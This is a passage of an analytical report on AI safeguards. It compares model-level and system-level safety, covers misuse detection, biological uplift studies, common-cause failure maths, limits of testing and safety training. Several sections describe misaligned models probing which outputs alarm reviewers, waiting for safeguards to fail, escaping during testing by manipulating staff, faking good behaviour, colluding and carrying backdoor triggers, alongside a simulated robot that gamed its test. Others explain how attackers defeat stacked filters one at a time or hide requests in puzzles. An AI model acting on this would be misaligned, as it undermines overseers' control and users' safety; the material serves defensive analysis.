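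Only about one block in 12 is correct. To make half the blocks correct, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11,000.

Whether these results are acceptable depends on the stakes. The detector blocks about 11 harmless requests for every harmful one, so it is worth using if one harmful request does more than 11 times as much damage as one mistaken refusal. Help with making a dangerous pathogen would easily exceed that ratio. A single phishing email might not, since most such emails fail and the criminal can write another by hand. The calculation is the same whether a separate classifier blocks the request or the model refuses it, so moving the detector outside the model improves it only if it gets more information there.

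A whole account provides more information than a single request. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a criminal, that every account sends two requests, and that the provider acts only if the same detector flags both. Out of a million accounts, the provider catches 81 of the 100 criminals and only about one innocent user. This assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, which they often won't be. A vaccine researcher whose work is flagged once will probably be flagged again. If innocent users who are flagged on their first request have a one in ten chance of being flagged on their second, the provider catches about 100 innocent users along with the 81 criminals. That is still much better than acting on the first request alone, which would block 90 criminals and about 1,000 innocent users.

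Narayanan and Kapoor give further reasons why investigating accounts is easier than judging requests. An account may contain hundreds of requests, and human analysts can take their time reviewing them. If the attack has already happened, analysts can also use it as evidence of intent, for example by matching posts in a disinformation campaign to text the model wrote. However, the investigation often comes after the harm. It also requires a company that hosts the model and keeps records, so it doesn't work against a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor found little reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers published little about it.

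Developers can also have a system check for context before the model answers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving answers that could be used for good or harm only to users whose identity the provider has verified. This would help the vaccine researcher, who could prove her identity. The proposal is only an outline, and its title overstates the case, since a verified user can still lie about their purpose or have their password stolen. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers to such questions, leaving out the harmful details, as an alternative to refusing or fully complying. Partial answers work better for chemistry than for phishing, because a phishing email has no harmful detail to leave out.

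### Assessing a component without its context

Some engineers think it makes little sense to call a model safe even when nobody is hiding anything. Khlaaf regards alignment as a requirement that a system should meet, not as a safety measure, and argues that assessors cannot work out the risks of a general-purpose model until someone states what it is for. She wants to borrow a concept from automated driving, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in a storm. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general.

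Khlaaf would therefore require a separate risk assessment for every intended use of a model. This is a lot of work for a developer whose customers find thousands of uses, but the customers could do most of it because they know what they are building.

Kroll and colleagues make a more modest claim that is easier to defend. They accept that a model needs good properties, such as fairness, alignment and robustness to unusual inputs, but deny that these properties establish safety. In their view, safety is emergent, meaning that it arises from how components interact and is hard to describe one component at a time. They apply this to the largest models too. Treating such a model as a single component does not remove the interactions, because the model still combines a vast range of inputs and human decisions.

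A tool made by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, illustrates the problem. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which suggests that part of its apparent accuracy came from cases doctors had already recognised.

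*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety assessment. In downstream safety, the traditional kind, engineers study a product in the setting where people will use it. AI developers mostly practise upstream safety, in which they ask what a model can do in general, such as explain how to make a bomb or evade human control. The paper uses the example of a humanoid robot to show why the setting matters. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers have to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, it mainly endangers maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

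The car industry has a standard method, called "safety element out of context", for assessing a part before anyone knows where it will be used. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for parts simpler than an AI model. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or use motors only at the rear. The engineers had to analyse every arrangement, which was harder than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than the motor.

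Context also affects how to read test results. Safety engineers might aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations, while tests of AI models can show that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) succeed in tens of percent of attempts. McDermid and colleagues say the jailbreak rate looks very far from acceptable, but that whether it is acceptable depends on how the model is used. A jailbroken recipe assistant with no tools and no dangerous knowledge can do very little harm, but the same success rate would be intolerable for an agent that controls a power station.

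McDermid and colleagues still see a role for safety work by the model's developer. Google DeepMind watches for models that reach certain thresholds, such as the ability to fully automate cyberattacks or to help non-experts develop known biological threats. McDermid and colleagues compare these abilities to what aircraft engineers call particular risks. The standard example is an engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. Because such abilities matter in so many settings, it is sensible for the developer to test for them once. The developer could also tell deployers how its models tend to fail. If the maker of a self-driving car knows that a model does badly in conditions unlike its training data, it can check whether British roads differ enough from American ones to make the car dangerous.

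### Replies from the defenders of model-level safety

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen O'Keefe, May 2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor. O'Keefe thinks they make several important points and some incorrect ones. He argues that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system or the deployment setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models is useful, and they list exceptions to their rule. O'Keefe would presumably make the list longer. The case of nude images supports him because it shows that a model can sometimes prevent harm by refusing a whole category. But his position is so moderate that it gives a developer little help in deciding where to spend additional money.

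*Position* (2026), a paper about limiting what models can do, distinguishes alignment, which often depends on context and preferences, from capability control, which sets hard limits that should hold even against people who try to get around them. Developers can set these limits through the training data, changes to the weights or safeguards around the model. Each method has its own typical failures, so the paper recommends using them together. One difficulty it lists is that a model can combine things it learned separately. A developer might remove every document about a weapon, but the model could still work out the missing information from ordinary chemistry.

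Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, had already raised a more fundamental objection when he criticised policy proposals that treat AI like an ordinary product, which a company builds, tests, and then either releases or sends back for more work. Such rules are based on the assumptions that tests reveal how the product will behave and that it can do little harm before release. He thinks both assumptions fail for advanced AI.

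Korzekwa gives examples of tests that went wrong. A simulated robot was supposed to learn from human feedback to grasp an object, but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. In another experiment, a researcher measured each simulated organism in a separate test environment to eliminate any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stopped reproducing there. He also warns that a capable AI might cause harm before release by escaping during testing, either by exploiting a hardware flaw or by manipulating a staff member.

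These examples show that an optimising process will exploit a badly designed test. They are weak evidence that a large model will seek power, because the organisms had no plans and the robot did not try to leave its simulation. Incidents with real agents are better evidence. Korzekwa also accepts that product safety rules could help when combined with other measures. His criticism applies to both levels, since an engineer who tests a complete AI system before release also relies on its behaviour under observation.

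His worry about escape leads to the main argument for prioritizing model-level safety. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a bad person using a model that has no aims of its own, but a model could also have aims that conflict with its developer's. Such a model reads its own instructions, sees which actions the harness blocks, and may learn which outputs make reviewers suspicious. A filter that stops 99% of ordinary errors could then stop a far smaller share of deliberate attempts, because the model can look for the other 1%. A more capable model would be better at this, and if its abilities kept growing, the barriers would eventually fail and people's safety would depend on the model's aims.

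This argument works best against safeguards that have to recognise bad behaviour, such as filters and human reviewers. It works less well against safeguards that withhold a permission. A refund agent that has no access to a tool for paying new bank accounts cannot pay one, whatever its aims, unless it finds a flaw in the software or persuades an employee to help. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how good the model is at finding flaws and persuading people, compared with how carefully the deployer has built the rest of the system. Only testing can settle this, and the answer will change as models improve.

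If tests cannot reliably show what a model will do after release, as Korzekwa maintains, then developers also cannot be sure that safety training has given it good aims. They then have more need of barriers, even imperfect ones, which is a further difficulty for the view that they should concentrate on the model. Kroll and colleagues do not answer the argument about misaligned models. They reject questions about risk "from AI" itself, particularly from hypothetical future systems, because they think such questions distract from how real systems cause harm.

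### Do models help people make biological weapons?

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that information on creating pathogens was readily available on the internet, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. They allowed that a model could help somewhat, as with almost any knowledge work, but said that most of the questions would be about ordinary biology. If models add little, there is less reason to make them refuse such questions.

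The largest public trial of this claim gives it some support. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants had no written protocols and received training only in safety and the use of AI models. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI models, and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

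Four people in the group with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage to more than a doubling.

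The trial's details fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that much of the difficulty is practical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with one's hands. On the molecular cloning task, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. However, the trial tested novices who had only eight weeks and no human guidance, and it used models that are now more than a year old, so it does not show that refusals are useless.

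Anthropic's assessment of a newer model, Mythos 5, concerns people with far greater resources. In June 2026, the company said it was treating the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, a threshold it calls CB-1. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also said Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

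This is a company's judgement about its own product, not the result of a randomised trial. Anthropic might gain from making its model sound powerful, though it also has reasons not to advertise that the model could help with weapons. The statement does not contradict the trial, because a team with a laboratory and trained staff has already solved many of the problems that stopped the undergraduates. Reliable expert advice from a model could help such a team much more than it helps a novice. The claim that models add little to biological misuse is therefore reasonable for novices using the models of mid-2025, but it may not hold for experts using the models of 2026.

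Anthropic responded by releasing one model in two forms. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, passes certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is the same model without some of these safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, published in September, describes the same arrangement. The company acknowledges that the safeguards are stricter than ideal, and it warned when announcing Fable 5 that harmless requests would sometimes trigger the classifiers.

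Both sides can use this case. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the only sure way to stop a model from helping bioterrorists would be for it to refuse all bioengineering requests. Anthropic has not gone that far, but according to HLTH (2026), a health industry organisation, Fable 5 sends many biology and chemistry requests to the other model. The safeguard is also outside the model, since the two products share a model but give different answers. Yet Anthropic added the safeguard because of capabilities it found by testing the model. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar practice, in which developers use red teaming as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

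Rescorla (2026), in a July report on AI and security, considers it impractical to prevent sophisticated users from misusing models. If he is right, Anthropic's safeguards may be least effective against well-resourced groups, which are the company's main concern, because such groups can spend months looking for a way past them. Experiments are needed to determine how well classifiers resist this kind of effort.

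### Agents that see more of the context

The model in the phishing example wrote one email and was never shown the attachment, but an agent could carry out the whole attack. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an AI system that searches social media for information about a victim, writes the phishing email, takes over the account, copies the data and hides the traces. They mention this as an ability that red teams should watch for, but it also weakens their argument. If the agent had already written the malicious attachment, the purpose of the email would be clear from its earlier work. A developer could therefore train the agent to refuse this attack and still write marketing emails.

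O'Keefe has since worked on a proposal of this kind. Reletter's listing for his newsletter, *Jural Networks*, summarises the proposal, which is that developers should design AI agents to refuse to take illegal actions for the people they work for. This would be hard to apply to a model that sees a single email, because writing the email is usually legal. It makes more sense for an agent that logs in to a stranger's account.

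Criminals can respond by hiding the context again, dividing the job between several sessions or several companies' models so that each receives only an innocent part. The requests then look like anyone else's, and the calculation about refusals applies again. If all the sessions belong to one account, the provider may still notice the pattern, but no provider can see what a criminal did with a competitor's model. Criminals can also lie, for example by telling the agent that a company has hired them to test its security.

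The strength of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on who supplies the context. It remains strong when a criminal runs the agent, because he decides what the agent sees. When a retailer runs it, much of the information comes from order records that customers cannot edit, such as the date of a first refund, so the agent has a better basis for its decisions even if a customer lies in an email.

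More context also makes a misaligned agent more dangerous. The records that help it recognise fraud might also show it which payments the staff check and how long the staff take to notice a mistake. The retailer has to show the agent a customer's order history to get sensible decisions about refunds, but it does not need to show the agent how the fraud monitoring works.

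## Calculating how far stacked safeguards can be trusted

A deployer with several safeguards needs to know how often all of them will fail at once. People often picture this with the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason proposed around 1990. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. The holes change size and position over time, and an accident happens when holes in every slice line up.

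Dung and Mai (2025) give the simplest calculation in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Suppose that ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and that harm follows only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply, and all ten fail once in ten billion times. If the safeguards always fail together, all ten fail one time in ten, which is a billion times more often, and nine of them add nothing.

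Critics say that people apply the Swiss cheese model too widely and with too little support from other models. For this calculation, its main weakness is that it does not explain why the holes exist, so it cannot show whether they line up by chance or because of a shared cause. James Reason, who developed the model, did consider causes, and distinguished active failures, such as a navigation error, from latent ones, which can lie dormant for months. If a retailer's budget cut leaves both its fraud team and its approval desk short of staff, that one latent failure puts holes in two slices. Multiplying the slices' failure rates ignores such cases. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that published attempts to quantify AI risk also tend to overlook dependencies between events.

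### The beta factor

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one shared cause makes several safeguards fail, as when a flood disabled most of Fukushima's generators. The nuclear industry has led work on calculating such failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the industry's first guideline to 1975.

The simplest method, which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes, divides each safeguard's failures into two parts. A share β comes from causes that disable all the safeguards together, and the rest occur independently. If two safeguards each fail with probability p, the probability that both fail is:

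P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause defeats both safeguards, and the second is the probability that both fail separately at the same time. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081, so P is about 0.0011. That is about 11 times the 0.0001 expected if the safeguards failed independently. The table extends the calculation to three safeguards by cubing the quantity in the second term instead of squaring it.

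| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | About 1 in 925 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

At a β of 10%, the third safeguard adds almost no protection, and no number of further safeguards can bring the probability below 1 in 1,000. With only two safeguards, halving β to 5% lowers the probability to about 1 in 1,700. A deployer should therefore spend money on making the existing safeguards less alike before adding another. Common causes have an even larger effect on Dung and Mai's ten safeguards. If a tenth of the safeguards' failures have a common cause, all ten fail together about once in 100 times instead of once in ten billion.

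The formula is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard, when it might disable only two out of three. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the risk models that American regulators use for nuclear plants rely on a more detailed method, the alpha-factor model, which separately estimates the share of failures that disable two components, three components and so on. Both methods need data on past failures. Nuclear operators have decades of records for pumps and valves, but AI developers replace their models too quickly to build up similar records.

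### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate people would fail independently. In N-version programming, several such versions run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions do fail independently.

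Knight and Leveson had students at universities in Virginia and California write 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

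The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

In one extreme case, a California program failed all 323 tests that a Virginia program failed, although chance alone would produce less than one shared failure on average. The students made the same mistakes because they found the same things difficult. For example, four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

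The second program was still very useful. Averaged over all possible pairs, two programs failed together on about 13 tests in a million, while a single program failed on about 700. If failures were independent, a pair would have failed together on only about 0.4 tests in a million, so assuming independence would have understated the risk by a factor of more than 30. Even so, running two programs and stopping whenever they disagreed would have removed about 98% of undetected failures. The average beta factor was about 2%. A system only gets this benefit if it can do something safe when its parts disagree. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the results differed. A retailer could similarly hold a refund when its checks disagree.

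Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other programs. The programs they tested were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli (1991) write in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments by other researchers confirmed the main conclusion.

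### Using one model to check another

AI developers often use one language model to check another's work, which raises the same problem of shared mistakes. Language models have also revived interest in N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions of a program from one specification, now that models have made code so cheap. The lower cost answers the old objection that several versions are too expensive, but it doesn't stop the versions from sharing mistakes. The students in 1984 at least had different educations, whereas two copies of a model have the same weights, and models from different developers have learned from much of the same public text.

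The protection a checker adds depends on how often it misses the mistakes that the first model actually makes, which can be very different from its miss rate on a general test. Suppose that 1% of false refund claims fool a retailer's AI agent, and that a second model, which checks each refund, misses 5% of false claims in a general test. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 1 in 2,000 false claims will get past both. But the claims that fool the agent are probably the most convincing ones. If half of them also fool the checker, 1 in 200 false claims will get past both.

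Suppose the reviewer is replaced with a simple program that checks the payments database. The program misses 10% of false claims, for reasons unrelated to how convincing an email is, such as missing records. Only 1 false claim in 1,000 then gets past both the agent and the program. The program looks half as good as the second model in a general test, but it lets through a fifth as many false claims when combined with the agent. Dung and Mai make the same point about research priorities, arguing that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a more reliable one if it fails in different conditions from the techniques already in use.

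In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on their experience with safety-critical software. They have little doubt that using different components makes a system more reliable, but they think it is very hard to say by how much, or to show that it helps in a particular case. They therefore also recommend guards, which are components that check a system's behaviour while it runs and that engineers can verify thoroughly. Guards work best where checking an answer is simpler than producing it. Checking that a shop has not already paid a refund is much simpler than holding a conversation with a customer. They are less impressed by developers who respond to a risk mainly by fine-tuning the model, which they say "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse".

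### Do alignment techniques fail in the same conditions?

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making a model pursue the right goals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model judges the answers. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and developers then train a stronger system on the combined result. Representation engineering finds and alters the activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own.

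They then ask which of these techniques might fail under each of seven conditions. The results below come from the table in their paper.

| Condition | Techniques that might fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
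| The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour elsewhere | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
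| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest techniques to add to current training methods, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. A developer that used all three would therefore have much less protection than one might expect from three techniques. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since they share only the last weakness in the table, but Dung and Mai acknowledge that nobody knows whether debate works in practice. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in the table, but their cost gives companies a reason to avoid them.

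These are two researchers' judgements, which they call exploratory, and their text does not always match their table. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as having no problems with deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The comparison also cannot give a value for β, because two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception might still fail on different occasions.

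Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, testing and governance, but say these are promising additions because they differ so much from the seven techniques. This is a good argument for combining model-level and system-level safeguards. A model that fakes good behaviour could defeat several kinds of training at once, but a $50 refund limit applies whether or not the model is faking. The limit might fail because of a software bug or a wrong setting, but these have little to do with how the developer trained the model. A classifier trained in much the same way as the model it monitors would add less protection.

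### How much testing can prove

A developer could avoid estimating β by testing the complete system and counting failures. This works well for failures that are fairly common. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So if a refund agent handles 3,000 realistic test claims without a mistake, the retailer can be 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 claims, which may be good enough for refunds on kettles.

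Very rare failures are much harder to rule out. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated that if a system fails about once in ten billion hours, the first failure would take more than a century to appear on average, even with 10,000 copies running at once.

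Testing cannot establish that safeguards are independent either. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, about 300 times as high, engineers would most likely still see no joint failure in a century of testing, and might conclude that the versions were independent. Experiments can reveal frequent shared failures, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they cannot rule out rare ones.

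Fixing each failure as it appears helps less and less over time. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives test data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, and the remaining ones take much longer to appear. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so earlier tests are weaker evidence about the repaired program. This is a greater concern for AI, because retraining a model to fix one behaviour can change others.

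Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can run millions of test prompts in parallel. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier paper and agreed that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible for ordinary software. They thought the main doubt would then be whether the test equipment and the method of judging answers could be trusted. For language models, another model often judges the answers. If it has the same blind spot as the model under test, it will report no failures in that area, however many trials are run.

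McDermid and colleagues suggest a partial solution to the shortage of failures. For the worst harms, even one incident is too many, so a developer could instead set a target for how often its guardrails are triggered, which happens often enough to count. But to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from these events, the developer still has to know how often the remaining guardrails would fail in the same situation, which again depends on whether the guardrails' failures share causes.

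### Attackers do not choose inputs at random

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that a result from one environment may not hold in another. An attacker changes the environment on purpose. If one prompt in a million gets past a filter, ordinary users will almost never write it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day, and the filter will fail every time.

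Attackers can also undo much of the benefit of stacking safeguards, even if the safeguards are independent. Suppose three filters each stop 99% of attempts. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack succeeded needs about a million random attempts on average. But if error messages reveal which filter blocked each attempt, he can work on the filters one at a time, keeping the tricks that already work. If those tricks can be combined, he needs about 100 attempts per filter, or 300 in total. Deployers can therefore make attacks much harder by giving the same error message for every block and suspending accounts after a few blocked attempts. Red-team results for classifiers are more informative if they include the effort each successful attack took, since the percentage of prompts blocked depends on which prompts the testers chose.

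A misaligned model could have a similar effect without an outside attacker, by waiting for a situation where it expects the safeguards to fail. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a harmful behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a specific trigger. Random tests would be very unlikely to include the trigger.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers protect nuclear plants from attack. The engineers usually define a "design basis threat", the most capable attacker the plant must withstand, and check the defences against it instead of giving attackers a failure probability. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt whether anyone can list enough such threats to cover the many uses of a general AI model. The method is still useful for a narrow product. For example, a retailer could decide that its agent must withstand a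 customer with ten accounts and a month to experiment.

### Proofs that perfect safeguards are impossible

Theorists have also published proofs that some kinds of safeguard can never be perfect. One kind of proof, about safety training, treats a trained model as a mixture of a safe character, which has nearly all the weight, and a harmful one. Suppose training has reduced the harmful character's share to one in a million, and an attacker writes sentences that are each four times as likely to come from the harmful character as from the safe one. Each sentence multiplies the odds of harmful behaviour by four, so after ten sentences the odds have risen about a millionfold and the model is roughly as likely to behave harmfully as safely.

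The proof assumes that training leaves some trace of the harmful behaviour, that the attacker can write a long enough prompt, and that the model responds to the prompt as the mixture predicts. A model that became more cautious with each odd sentence would violate the last assumption. The proof also doesn't show how to find the right sentences, which may be very difficult.

Other proofs concern filters. A classic result in computer science implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible piece of code, whether running it would do harm. This limit applies only to filters that must be right about every case, so a filter can avoid it by rejecting any code it cannot verify, though it will then block some harmless code. A second result is more relevant to language models because it concerns filters with much less computing power than the model they protect. An attacker can hide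 a request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, no such filter can reliably distinguish some harmful prompts from harmless ones. The developer can respond by giving the filter more computing power, blocking text the filter cannot read, or checking the model's answer as well, though the model might encode its answer too.

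Dung and Mai cite a 2025 paper by the philosopher Marcus Arvan, who argues that perfect alignment is provably impossible and that controlling misaligned models is the best anyone can hope for. They also caution that even a mathematical guarantee of safety could allow a catastrophe if it defined safety too narrowly.

These results do not rule out safeguards that fail rarely enough to be useful. A retailer, for example, can accept a few wrongful refunds. The results matter more where a single failure would be catastrophic, because a determined attacker may need to find only one weakness. The proofs about training and filters do not apply to permission limits, which do not have to recognise a harmful request.

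## Experiments on safety built into the model

Safety training that is imperfect in theory can still prevent most harm in practice, so developers measure its effect by experiment. They train a model to behave in a certain way, such as refusing dangerous requests, and then count how often it does so. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 showed large improvements on the cases researchers tested, but they also showed that a model can do well in one kind of test and badly in another.

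### How developers train a property into a model

Developers first train a model to predict text from a huge collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge. Safety training mostly comes afterwards and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests paired with good responses and adjusts the model's weights to make similar responses more likely. For the refund agent, one example might pair an abusive email with a polite reply that asks for the order number.

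Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own responses, each one receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores often come from a separate model that has learned which responses people prefer. OpenAI has also broken a written policy into clauses and scored each response against them. A rule for the refund agent might check whether a reply contains another customer's address.

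A model trained only on examples and scores never reads the policy behind them. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches the model to reason about the policy itself. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI makes the training examples:

1. The developer attaches the relevant policy to a request and tells a model to consult it.
2. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then an answer.
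3. A second model, which also has the policy, discards unsafe answers.
4. The developer removes the policy from the request and trains the model on the reasoning and answers that remain.

The model therefore learns to apply the policy even when the text is not in front of it. Reinforcement learning then refines the behaviour.

After training, the developer can measure only what the model does on particular inputs. Suppose a refund agent ignores instructions hidden in white text in 990 of 1,000 test emails. The developer can only infer that the agent will also resist 99% of next month's attacks. Concluding that it resists them because it has learned to protect customers' privacy requires a bigger inference, since an agent that had only learned to distrust white text might get the same score.

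The great advantage of training safety into a model is that every copy of the weights has it. A shop, a bank and a hospital that rent the same model all benefit from its safety training, whatever software they add, but they also share any weakness that the tests missed.

### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. Yuan and colleagues illustrate a problem with this approach using a question about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model refused when the wording sounded slightly malicious but gave detailed instructions when the same question read like an engineering exercise. The model had learned to respond to the tone of the request more than to the danger of the answer. A later paper on safer responses, *ALTSTEER* (2026), cites their work in describing safety centred on refusals as potentially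 "shallow and brittle".

For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to what it calls safe completions. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each response receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The reward r is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous chemistry question is very helpful but clearly unsafe (h = 1, s = 0). A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless (h = 0.1, s = 1), and a general explanation is safe and fairly useful (h = 0.6, s = 1). Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation. But a very helpful answer that breaks the policy slightly (h = 1, s = 0.8) would earn 0.8. The formula gives no reward for clearly unsafe answers, but it lets the model trade a little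 safety for more helpfulness.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method in a controlled experiment, training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two models that also differ in many other ways. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, generated four responses to each, and had another model grade the responses.

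In the controlled experiment, safe completions made the model safer on ambiguous requests and left its safety about the same on clearly harmless or clearly malicious ones. The model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly mild, as one would expect from a reward that tolerates mild violations. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones, though other differences between the two models may explain some of this.

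People then compared responses to 2,000 of the prompts, without knowing which model wrote which response and without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Responses rated safe | Comparisons in which it was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

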